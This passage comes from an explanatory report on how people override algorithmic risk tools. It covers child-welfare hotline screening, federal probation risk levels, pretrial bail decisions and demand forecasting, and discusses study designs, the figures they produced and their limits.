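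Keeping only the recalculated score leads to the opposite mistake. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff screened in about 77% of the reports that should have had a flag, whether or not it appeared. At that rate, they screened out roughly 450 of the 1,958 reports with missing flags. The recalculated scores would make these look like overrides of the flag, although staff never saw one. The fault had also silently removed the requirement for a supervisor's approval in those cases.

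### Whether staff noticed the error

De-Arteaga and colleagues show that staff departed from wrong scores, but not that staff knew the scores were wrong. Although the tool did not display the data behind a score, staff could read the county's records themselves and had heard what the caller said. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that call workers made their own recommendation before they ran the tool. A worker who had already read of three earlier reports on a family could disagree with a low score without suspecting a fault in the tool.

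Decisions made before the tool was introduced support this explanation. Staff had no scores then, but they still screened in reports with high recalculated scores more often. They were evidently using some of the same information as the model.

The errors were also not random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from a report's other characteristics. They found that the odds of screening in were about 1.7 times as high when the shown score was too low as when it was correct, after adjusting for the recalculated score, the type of allegation, the month and the call worker. If staff had only corrected the error, the odds would have been equal. These families may have been at higher risk for reasons that even the recalculated score missed.

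It is also unclear whether children were better off. Among investigated reports, the share that led to services rose from 18% to 21% after the tool's introduction, and the share connected to an existing case rose from 19% to 23%. Among investigated reports with shown scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff chose well, but the decision to offer services is another worker's judgement and does not show whether the services helped. The county also could not learn what investigations of the families it screened out would have found.

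De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff coped well partly because they had access to the underlying records and had learned to make decisions without a score. This protection may weaken as experienced staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced hotline workers followed the scores more closely than did colleagues who had worked there before the tool was introduced.

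### Overrides and racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues asked whether staff widened or narrowed racial gaps in the tool's scores. They compared actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of screening in every child who scored 15 or more and no others. They used recalculated scores, which suit this comparison because they reflect the model working as intended.

Shortly before the study appeared, the county told the researchers that its own analysts used a different dataset and a better way of identifying children and active cases. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations on the county's data. The new analysis had 35,697 entries from after the tool's introduction, compared with 51,750 in the original.

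| Share screened in | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original data** | | | |
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Tool alone (imaginary) | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| **Revised data** | | | |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

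In both versions, the gap under staff decisions was less than half the gap under the tool alone. On the original data, staff screened out 22.3% of Black children and 17.6% of white children whom the tool alone would have screened in. They also screened in some children whom the tool would have screened out, which the published rates imply were about 13% of Black children and 19% of white children.

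Cheng and colleagues interviewed 13 call workers and supervisors to find out why they disagreed with the tool. Many thought it overstated the risk for families with long records in public systems and ignored the current allegation. In one case the tool gave a score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the worker saw no use in an investigation. Most said they did not set out to reduce racial gaps, although some deliberately allowed for bias in who gets reported. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found similar reasons in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers also disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention mainly to very high or low ones.

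The size of the racial gap under the tool alone depends on the hypothetical policy used to calculate it. Cheng and colleagues chose a cutoff score of 15 partly because it would have screened in about as many children as staff did. On the revised data, however, the tool alone would have screened in about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% for staff. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the overall screen-in rate constant, and still found a smaller gap for staff (9 percentage points) than for the tool alone (15 points). They found no sign that staff followed the scores more closely for one racial group than for the other. The smaller gap came from the other information that staff used.

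Some of these figures are not override rates. An Associated Press report carried by Medical Xpress (2022) said that staff in the study disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. But until December 2017 some of the recalculated scores differed from those staff had seen, and the hypothetical policy treats a medium score as advice to screen out, which the tool did not give. Cheng and colleagues report that staff screened out 21% of children with "mandatory" flags, but because of the score differences, that figure may include children whose flag never appeared.

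Stapleton and colleagues also withdrew a conclusion about accuracy. On the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. On the revised data, staff were slightly ahead, at 50.4% to 48.4%. These figures count a decision to screen in as right if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the child again. Staff told the researchers that they were looking for immediate danger, which is different from either outcome. An investigation can also make foster care more likely, so the decision to screen in can affect the outcome used to judge it.

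Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the comparison with the tool alone is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool. The study uses 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare staff decisions before and after the county introduced it. The gap between reports involving Black and white children was about 11 points before the tool and narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards, mainly among high-risk reports.

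The two findings are compatible, because the tool's scores could produce a larger gap than staff decisions do while staff who see the scores produce a smaller gap than they did without them. The second finding is less certain, because something else may have changed in 2016. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues found similar trends for both groups before then. Using data that ended in 2017, Fogliato and colleagues found a gap of 9 points both before and after the tool was introduced. The fault may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, since most of the flags on high-risk reports were missing during that period.

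*Better Together?* (2025) provides stronger causal evidence from a randomised experiment elsewhere, and reports that giving workers access to a similar tool reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only 4% of the children in that setting were Black, whereas about half of the reports in Allegheny County involved Black children.

A smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions, because the groups may face different risks. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted apparent mistakes, using later removal from home to identify them, and found that these mistakes fell for both groups. This measure has the same weakness as the accuracy figures, because a child's removal depends partly on the decision to investigate.

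### The tool and its monitoring today

The county still uses the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the current version predicts only whether a court will remove a child within two years of an investigation. Staff still need a supervisor's approval to screen out the highest-risk reports. The tool now also labels some reports low risk if they have low scores and involve no young children, and staff can screen these in without approval.

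In both cases, staff see a label instead of a number. An evaluator therefore needs a record of both the label and the hidden score. Otherwise, a fault in either could be mistaken for a change in staff behaviour.

The county's page on the tool lists evaluations from 2018 and 2019. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) later summarised a second evaluation by Stanford researchers. The county's page does not mention regular reports on overrides or routine checks of the scores shown against recalculated ones. Even a simple check, such as rerunning a sample of each month's reports on freshly retrieved data, could catch a fault like the one in 2016 within weeks.

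## Probation officers who changed risk levels

Federal probation officers in the United States also override a risk model, but the results of their overrides are much easier to observe than those in Allegheny County. The people they supervise live in the community whether an officer raises, lowers or keeps their risk level, so researchers can count new arrests in every group. By contrast, a defendant whom a judge jails before trial has little chance of being re-arrested.

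### The risk assessment and two kinds of override

Most people on federal supervision are on supervised release after leaving prison. The rest received probation without a prison sentence. Officers assess both groups with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), scoring 15 items on criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitude to supervision. The total, from 0 to 18, places each person in one of four risk levels: low (0 to 5), low/moderate (6 to 9), moderate (10 to 12) or high (13 or more).

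An officer who thinks the risk level is wrong can change it, which is an output override. Under federal court policy, overrides should be rare, and a supervising officer must approve each one. *Policy overrides* are for people convicted of sex offences, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. For sex offences, the policy used to recommend the highest level until the officer had assessed how dangerous the person was. Any other change is a *discretionary override*, which the officer must justify in writing.

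As with the OCC's categories for lenders, the distinction helps to separate a bad rule from bad judgement, but the labels on file aren't reliable. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, June 2016) used text mining to sort the reasons officers had written for 3,121 overrides labelled discretionary. In 45% of them, the officer had given a policy reason, such as a sex offence or mental illness. Cohen and colleagues moved these cases to the policy group before analysing the results.

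### Re-arrests by original and changed level

The 2016 study covers 58,524 first assessments between August 2012 and December 2013. Officers overrode 9.4% of them, and about two-thirds of the overrides were for policy reasons. Only 2% of the overrides lowered the risk level. Among people convicted of sex offences, 77% had an override, and most of those overrides moved the person straight to the high risk level.

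An evaluator can find out whether the original or the new risk level predicted better by comparing the people whose level officers changed with the people they left at each of those two levels. The table makes this comparison for all the upward overrides, using arrests for new offences within 12 months.

| Change made by the officer | People moved | Re-arrest rate | Rate for people left at the original level | Rate for people left at the new level |
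|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to low/moderate | 928 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 10.9% |
| Low to moderate | 358 | 4.8% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Low to high | 1,272 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 32.0% |
| Low/moderate to moderate | 787 | 12.6% | 10.9% | 21.0% |
| Low/moderate to high | 1,157 | 10.8% | 10.9% | 32.0% |
| Moderate to high | 907 | 21.0% | 21.0% | 32.0% |

The third column almost matches the fourth, whereas it would match the last if the officers had been right. The largest excess over the original level's rate was 1.7 percentage points, for people moved from low/moderate to moderate, and a difference that small could be chance.

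Across all rows, officers moved 5,409 people up. The original levels imply about 505 re-arrests among them, and the new levels imply about 1,410. The actual number was about 520. Arrests for violent offences followed the same pattern. For example, the rate was 0.6% both for people whom officers moved from low to high and for those they left at low.

The overrides also doubled the number of people at the high risk level, from about 3,350 to 6,690, and reduced that level's re-arrest rate from 32% to about 22%. An evaluator who didn't have the original levels might blame the PCRA for that drop, as the validator in the earlier loan example blamed the bank's model.

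### Reasons that the score already included

Officers most often justified a discretionary override by citing substance abuse (35% of cases). Other common reasons were non-compliance (17%), electronic or other location monitoring (13%), employment (12%), criminal history (11%) and unpaid financial penalties (10%). An officer could give more than one reason.

Several of these reasons are already items in the PCRA. An officer who raises someone's level because of a drug problem may be counting the problem twice, may believe that the PCRA gives drug problems too little weight, or may know that this person's addiction is unusually severe. Outcomes could help decide between these explanations. If the officers were right, people moved up because of drugs should have more re-arrests than others with the same original level. Cohen and colleagues didn't break down re-arrests by reason, but suggested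 that future research look at specific types of discretionary override.

Location monitoring and financial penalties create work for an officer but don't necessarily make the person under supervision more likely to offend. An officer may raise the risk level simply because the case takes more time, and a re-arrest rate cannot show whether that was a mistake.

### Separating the rule from the officers' judgement

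*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) is a larger study that includes the same period and continues to July 2017. It followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment. Officers had changed the risk level of 27,480 of them (10.6%), and for these people the study compares the AUC of the original and changed levels.

| Type of override | People | AUC, original level | AUC, changed level |
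|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The fall to 0.51 for sex offences is weak evidence about officers' skill. Officers put 93% of these people at the high level, as the policy recommended, and the AUC is always 0.5 when everyone has the same level.

The sex-offence override doesn't rank people within the group it covers, and the re-arrest rates don't support putting that whole group at the highest risk level. Within two years, 13.6% of people with the override had a new arrest, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. Supporters of the policy could reply that it was meant to prevent rare but very serious crimes, which a count of all arrests doesn't measure well. Officers who favoured caution made a similar argument about community safety.

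The AUC fell by only 0.04 for discretionary overrides, but this understates the error. Officers usually moved people up by one level, and the AUC does not change when people stay in the same order. The comparison of re-arrest rates in the 2016 study is therefore more informative than the AUC alone.

The few downward overrides look better. The 2020 study includes 175 people whom officers had moved down to low at their own discretion, and about 17 (9.7%) had a new arrest within two years. The rate was 20.6% among people the PCRA had placed at low/moderate and whose level officers then changed at their discretion, mostly upwards. Officers seem to have picked out people who were safer than their scores indicated. They may have lowered a level only when they were very sure, in which case a policy that encouraged more reductions might not work as well.

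The drop in accuracy also looks smaller across a whole caseload, because officers leave most risk levels unchanged. The rates in the 2016 study imply that the AUC for all 58,524 people was about 0.70 using the original levels and 0.67 after officers' changes.

### Similar results in Canada and Ohio

Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, examined overrides of a different tool, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory. According to Cohen and colleagues' 2020 review of earlier work, the Canadian sample contained 1,905 people convicted of sexual offences and 24,245 convicted of other offences. Officers overrode the risk level for 35.1% of the first group and 15.1% of the second. Across both groups, they raised the level for 14.9% of people and lowered it for 1.6%. The final levels predicted reoffending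 less accurately than the original ones on every measure in the study.

A 2018 study by Guay and Parent, which the same review describes, suggests that overrides can reduce accuracy even when officers aren't mostly raising risk levels out of caution. Among 3,646 people in Canada, officers lowered 144 levels and raised 93, yet the AUC for the overridden cases fell. Accuracy also declined in a study of about 11,000 young people in Ohio, where officers overrode 7% of assessments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

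### Whether closer supervision hides the officers' success

Officers can defend their overrides by arguing that a higher risk level brings closer supervision, which may prevent the offences they feared. Clinical alerts are similarly hard to evaluate when a doctor acts on a warning and the harm never happens.

The higher levels brought more supervision. In the 2016 study, people whom officers moved from low to high had an average of 3.1 contacts a month, compared with 1.1 for people left at low. These contacts included the officer's conversations with relatives, employers and treatment providers. Treatment under contract with the probation office was also more common among low-risk people with any override (55%) than among those without one (10%), mainly because of treatment for sexual offending.

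But people whose own scores placed them at the high level received similar supervision, with 3.3 contacts a month, and 32% of them had a new arrest within a year. If the people moved up from low had been equally risky, their rate should have been similar, but it was 4.2%. Closer supervision therefore can't reconcile that rate with the claim that they belonged at the high level, unless it worked far better on them than on everyone else there.

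The extra contacts and treatment could still hide a smaller difference in risk. If they halved re-arrests, the people moved from low to high would have had a re-arrest rate of about 8.4% under ordinary low-level supervision, roughly twice the 4.0% for others at low. The officers would have been right that these people were riskier than their scores implied, but 8.4% is still below the 10.9% for the next level up. This possibility weakens the conclusion that the original level was exactly right much more than the conclusion that the new level was wrong.

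Some evidence suggests that extra supervision has little effect on low-risk people. Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp (2016) report in *The Supervision of Low-Risk Federal Offenders* that a policy of supervising low-risk people less closely did not compromise community safety. That finding concerns low-risk people in general, so it may not apply to the ones officers were worried about.

Closer supervision can also uncover offences that would otherwise go unnoticed. This would raise the re-arrest rate of the people moved up and make the officers' judgement look better than it was. The rate barely rose, so either this effect was small or prevention cancelled it out. Supervision can also reveal violations of probation conditions, such as missed appointments. Both studies left out arrests for these violations, but someone who goes back to prison for one has less time to commit a new offence.

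In the 2020 study, Cohen and colleagues' response to the supervision argument is weaker than the comparison above. They point out that the overall re-arrest rate among overridden people is 15.0% whether those people are grouped by original or changed level. The two rates must match because both groupings contain the same people and the same arrests, so they would match even if supervision had prevented half of all offences.

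The study also matched people with overrides to people without them who had similar PCRA scores and backgrounds in the same court districts. At the same final level, the odds of re-arrest were nearly 60% lower for people with overrides. Officers had moved most of them up to that level, while the others were there because of their scores. This result does not prove that supervision worked, because the odds would also be lower if the original levels were accurate and supervision had no effect.

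A trial could settle the question by randomly approving some requests for closer supervision and comparing outcomes between people whose requests were approved and those whose requests were denied. More simply, officers could record their estimate of a person's risk separately from the amount of supervision they want. An officer could then leave someone at low risk and still ask for weekly meetings because of a monitoring order. Researchers could check the risk estimate against later arrests without counting a request for more supervision as a failed prediction.

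### Changes to the policy

The federal courts have since changed the rule that produced the largest errors. According to the 2020 study, officers must now thoroughly investigate the background of a person convicted of a sex offence before they assign a supervision level. The courts also revised the PCRA's levels in mid-2017 to account for the risk of violence. The results above therefore describe the older system, and officers may use overrides differently now.

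Cohen and colleagues recommend using overrides sparingly rather than banning them. They warn that under a ban, officers might ignore the official level and supervise people more closely anyway, or change the item scores until the PCRA gives the level they want. The European loan officers did something similar when they could not override a rejection. They also cite advice from developers of risk tools that the override rate should not exceed 10%, or perhaps 2% to 3%. No study has established the best rate, and a low limit could discourage the downward overrides that seem to have been well judged.

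Later policy changes also affect what an override does. In June 2023, the journal Federal Probation published a white paper from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts on a change of policy for people at the low/moderate level. If officers supervise that level differently after a policy change, moving someone into it has a different effect. A chronology log like the one the OCC recommended to banks would therefore be useful here too.

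Reassessing people more often may be a better way to use what officers learn about them. According to a December 2024 study listed in U.S. Courts' *Supervision*, a list of articles from the journal, regularly reassessing fast-changing risk factors improved the PCRA's predictions for one group of cases. Officers still contribute their knowledge of the person under this approach, but in a standard form that researchers can test against later arrests.

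## Judges who departed from bail recommendations

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Many courts give the judge an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, along with a recommendation, which the judge is free to reject. A detained defendant cannot miss court and has little chance to commit a new crime. So when a judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

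### Two judges with the same record

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 of Judge A's defendants and 100 of Judge B's. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being rearrested before trial.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants the judge released | 80 | 80 |
| Misconduct among them | 8 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Defendants the judge detained by override | 20 | 20 |
| Detained defendants who would have committed misconduct | 12 (60%) | 2 (10%) |

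The court's files contain only the first three rows, which are identical for both judges. But Judge A's overrides prevented 12 cases of misconduct. Judge B's overrides prevented two and jailed 18 people who would not have committed misconduct, a result the judge could have matched by picking 20 people at random.

When a judge detains a defendant the algorithm recommended releasing, the court can't observe what the defendant would have done if released. When a judge releases a defendant the algorithm recommended detaining, the court learns what happens next. Court records therefore reveal more of a lenient judge's mistakes than a strict judge's, whose mistaken detentions go unrecorded.

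### What other judges' cases reveal

Judges A and B could have the same record simply because their defendants differed. Of Judge A's 100 defendants, 20 would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 10 of Judge B's. If the court assigned cases at random, both judges would get about the same mix of defendants.

Suppose it does, and a third judge releases all 100 such defendants, of whom 14 commit misconduct. Judges A and B should then each have had about 14 defendants who would commit misconduct if released. Each had eight among the people they released, which leaves about six among the 20 they detained. An evaluator can therefore estimate that 30% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, but can't identify which ones.

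*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this reasoning to 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The 62 judges worked rotating shifts in a court open 24 hours a day, so people arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less at random.

The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime. It recommended detention for everyone who scored 6 for new crime, which was about 16% of cases. Judges also received facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. They usually decided before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

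Angelova and colleagues count an override whenever the defendant's release or detention differed from the recommendation. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often than detention, more than half of the overrides (3,784 of 6,926) were detentions, and nobody can observe how those defendants would have behaved if released.

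Under this definition, a defendant who could not pay bail counts as detained, even if the judge expected the defendant to pay. In some of the 3,784 cases, the judge may therefore have misjudged the defendant's finances rather than deliberately departed from the algorithm.

### The same number of releases

A judge may override the algorithm because of a different view of who is risky, or simply because of a preference for releasing more or fewer people. To isolate the judge's skill at predicting risk, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

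**Effect of a judge's overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at that judge's release rate**

Both rates cover only released defendants. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the judge is compared with a policy of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does has an effect of zero, however strict or lenient the judge is. A positive effect means the judge's choices were less accurate than the algorithm's.

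Some defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate their outcomes. No judge released everyone, but many came close. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, fitted a straight line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if all defendants were released. They repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

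The method rests on three assumptions:

- Judges who work the same shifts receive similar defendants.
- The line remains accurate when extended to a release rate of 100%.
- Judges are trying to prevent misconduct and nothing else.

Without the first two, an evaluator could only assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

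With them, the estimate is 90%. On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than releasing defendants at random. The table shows how both results change with the method and the definition of misconduct.

| Analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
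| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent offences only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |

Most judges did worse than the algorithm in every row of the table, but the comparison with a lottery is much less certain. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the rate for all defendants was 14.7%, only about 9% of those detained would have committed misconduct, which would mean that judges had mostly jailed the wrong people. But the 14.7% estimate is uncertain enough that the share among those detained could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

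### What marked the better judges

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify each of them, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so their performance was not just luck.

To look for differences among judges, the researchers put a judge in a "high-skill" group if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This is a loose test, and the group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse. But the group's overall defendant misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

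Override rates did not distinguish high-skill judges from the rest, so a court could not have identified its weaker judges by counting overrides. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not distinguish them either. Police work was the only background characteristic clearly linked to performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

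Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, so the difference probably came from how they used other information. The low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. They also gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial staff, such as a warning that a defendant had threatened someone's safety.

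Low-skill judges also reacted more to dramatic cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' release rates barely changed. The difference between the groups falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Across all judges, the stricter decisions did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate.

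In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill group reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and money. They were also more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and pretrial supervision, while the low-skill group relied more on cash bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, part of the high-skill judges' success may come from how they manage defendants after release rather than from choosing the right ones to release. The study treats each decision as a choice between release and detention, so it cannot separate these two explanations.

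### Aims that the algorithm does not score

One could object that judges consider more than whether a defendant will miss court. A judge might release a single parent who is fairly likely to miss court, because detention would put the children in care. If the parent then misses court, the judge looks less skilled than the algorithm, although the judge may have predicted the risk accurately and decided it was worth taking.

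Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city tells judges to consider a defendant's characteristics only as they bear on the risk of misconduct. They also test whether judges had other aims. If judges cared mainly about serious crime, they should do better when the outcome is violent offences or the social cost of misconduct, but the table shows that they do not. If judges were trading accuracy for racial fairness, the less accurate ones should be fairer, but the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release. If judges favoured certain groups, the results should change when defendants are compared only with others in the same group, but at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm in every group tested, whether defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

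These checks make it less plausible that the objection explains the whole result, but they don't cover every aim a judge might have. For example, none of them compares parents with other defendants. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges pursued aims other than those the law sets, the results would still show that the judges fell short of their legal task, but not that they misjudged the risk.

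The reply also depends on bail having a narrow purpose. At sentencing, judges may legitimately weigh several aims, so an algorithm that scores only one of them is a poor standard for evaluating their overrides.

### A trial that randomised the recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues randomised the recommendation in Dane County, Wisconsin, instead of relying on differences between judges. A judge there chooses between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without a deposit, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay before release. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, using the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

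The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA, which was provided at random. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
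| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge made the same choice as the algorithm in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by less than six percentage points. An evaluator who had only the right-hand column might wrongly conclude that the judge followed the algorithm three times out of four.

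To find out whether those changes were improvements, Ben-Michael and colleagues define two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The court can observe only the first kind.

Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in the unseen mistakes without counting them. Suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants, of whom 800 would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows the figure of 800, but it should be about the same in both groups. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 620 people who then behave well, and with it, to 640. Unnecessary cash bail must therefore have fallen from 180 people to 160. If the unknown figure were 750 instead, it would have fallen from 130 to 110. The reduction is 20 either way:

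**Change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in signature bonds that turned out well)**

This approach works only if the recommendation affects defendants' behaviour solely through the judge's decision. That might not be the case if a judge told a defendant about a high risk score.

Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm never made decisions by itself in the trial. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases cannot affect the comparison. Where the judge chose a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail, the court saw how the defendant behaved. The only unknown outcomes are in cases where the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, which made up 89 of the 943 cases decided without the PSA. Assuming first that all 89 defendants would have behaved well on a signature bond, and then that none would,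 gives a range for the difference between judge and algorithm. Data from the other half of the trial can narrow that range.

Showing the judge the PSA made no significant difference to the rate of mistakes. This fits the wider evidence that Dyevre (2026) reviews in *Man and Machine*, which suggests that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. Its overall rate of mistakes was also significantly higher than the judge's when the outcome was new violent crime.

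Whether the judge or the algorithm is preferable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When the outcome was a missed court date, the evidence favoured the judge if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date, and was inconclusive below that ratio. It did not favour the PSA for any of the three outcomes at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model, and found that it, like the PSA, was harsher than the judge. Far more capable models have since replaced Llama 3.

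The definition of a mistake depends only on what a defendant would do on a signature bond, so cash bail counts as correct for someone who would miss court either way, even though it achieves nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that judging a decision by what would happen under both options requires stronger assumptions.

### Why the two studies favour different sides

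In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm did better than most judges, while in Dane County the judge did better than the algorithm. The places, tools and judges differed, and so did the research questions.

Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including the risk level at which it switched to cash bail. In cases the judge decided without the PSA, it recommended cash bail for about 36%, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Only 18% of defendants in the trial missed a court date and 25% committed a new crime, so a stricter rule was likely to impose cash bail on many people who would have attended court and committed no new crime.

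The PSA may therefore rank defendants reasonably well and still give poor recommendations because its threshold is too strict. If so, many of the judge's overrides would have corrected for the threshold rather than for errors in the ranking, and a county could raise the threshold with less work than building a new model. Testing this would require a comparison at equal rates of cash bail, which Ben-Michael and colleagues do not report.

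### Following without agreeing

Both studies concentrate on cases where the judge's decision differs from the algorithm's recommendation. In the other cases, the judge does not necessarily agree with the algorithm and may follow its recommendation for self-protection. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice and that person commits a violent crime, the judge may face an audit or a public outcry and cannot cite the recommendation in defense.

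McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build this into a model. Let *a* be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and *b* the cost of releasing someone who commits misconduct. The judge also bears a personal cost *d* if a release goes wrong after the algorithm recommended detention. In those cases, the judge releases a defendant only if the risk is no higher than this limit:

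**Highest acceptable risk = a ÷ (a + b + d)**

Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 4. With no personal cost, the judge accepts risks of up to 20%. If the personal cost *d* is 5, the limit falls to 10%. A judge who has considered the recommendation and still puts a defendant's risk at 15% would prefer to release that person but orders detention. The file records that the judge agreed with the algorithm, and because the defendant is in jail, no outcome can show that detention was unnecessary.

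In this model, judges who have more to lose personally follow the algorithm more and make worse decisions, because they stop acting on what they alone know. In some circumstances, giving judges a recommendation is worse than giving them none. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should recommend the cautious option less often, or give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain.

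There is evidence that recommendations affect judges in ways that have little to do with information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can share the blame. In *Who decides?*, an account of research on bail algorithms, McKay (2025) notes that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same.

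*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. The judges probably complied more because overriding the algorithm had become riskier for them, not because they trusted it more for a few weeks.

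A low override rate is weak evidence that judges think an algorithm is accurate, especially where the public or their superiors punish visible mistakes. Courts could learn more by asking judges to record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, as hotline workers in Allegheny County did. If a judge then switched from release to detention, the recommendation probably caused the change, but courts still couldn't tell from the file whether it had persuaded the judge or only made disagreeing riskier.

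## Managers who changed automated forecasts and orders

Many companies use software to forecast demand for each product, and planners change some of the forecasts before the company orders stock. The company learns its actual sales whichever forecast it used, so if it stores both forecasts and the sales, an evaluator can score both against the same result. This comparison isn't possible for a jailed defendant, because a court cannot observe how the defendant would have behaved after release.

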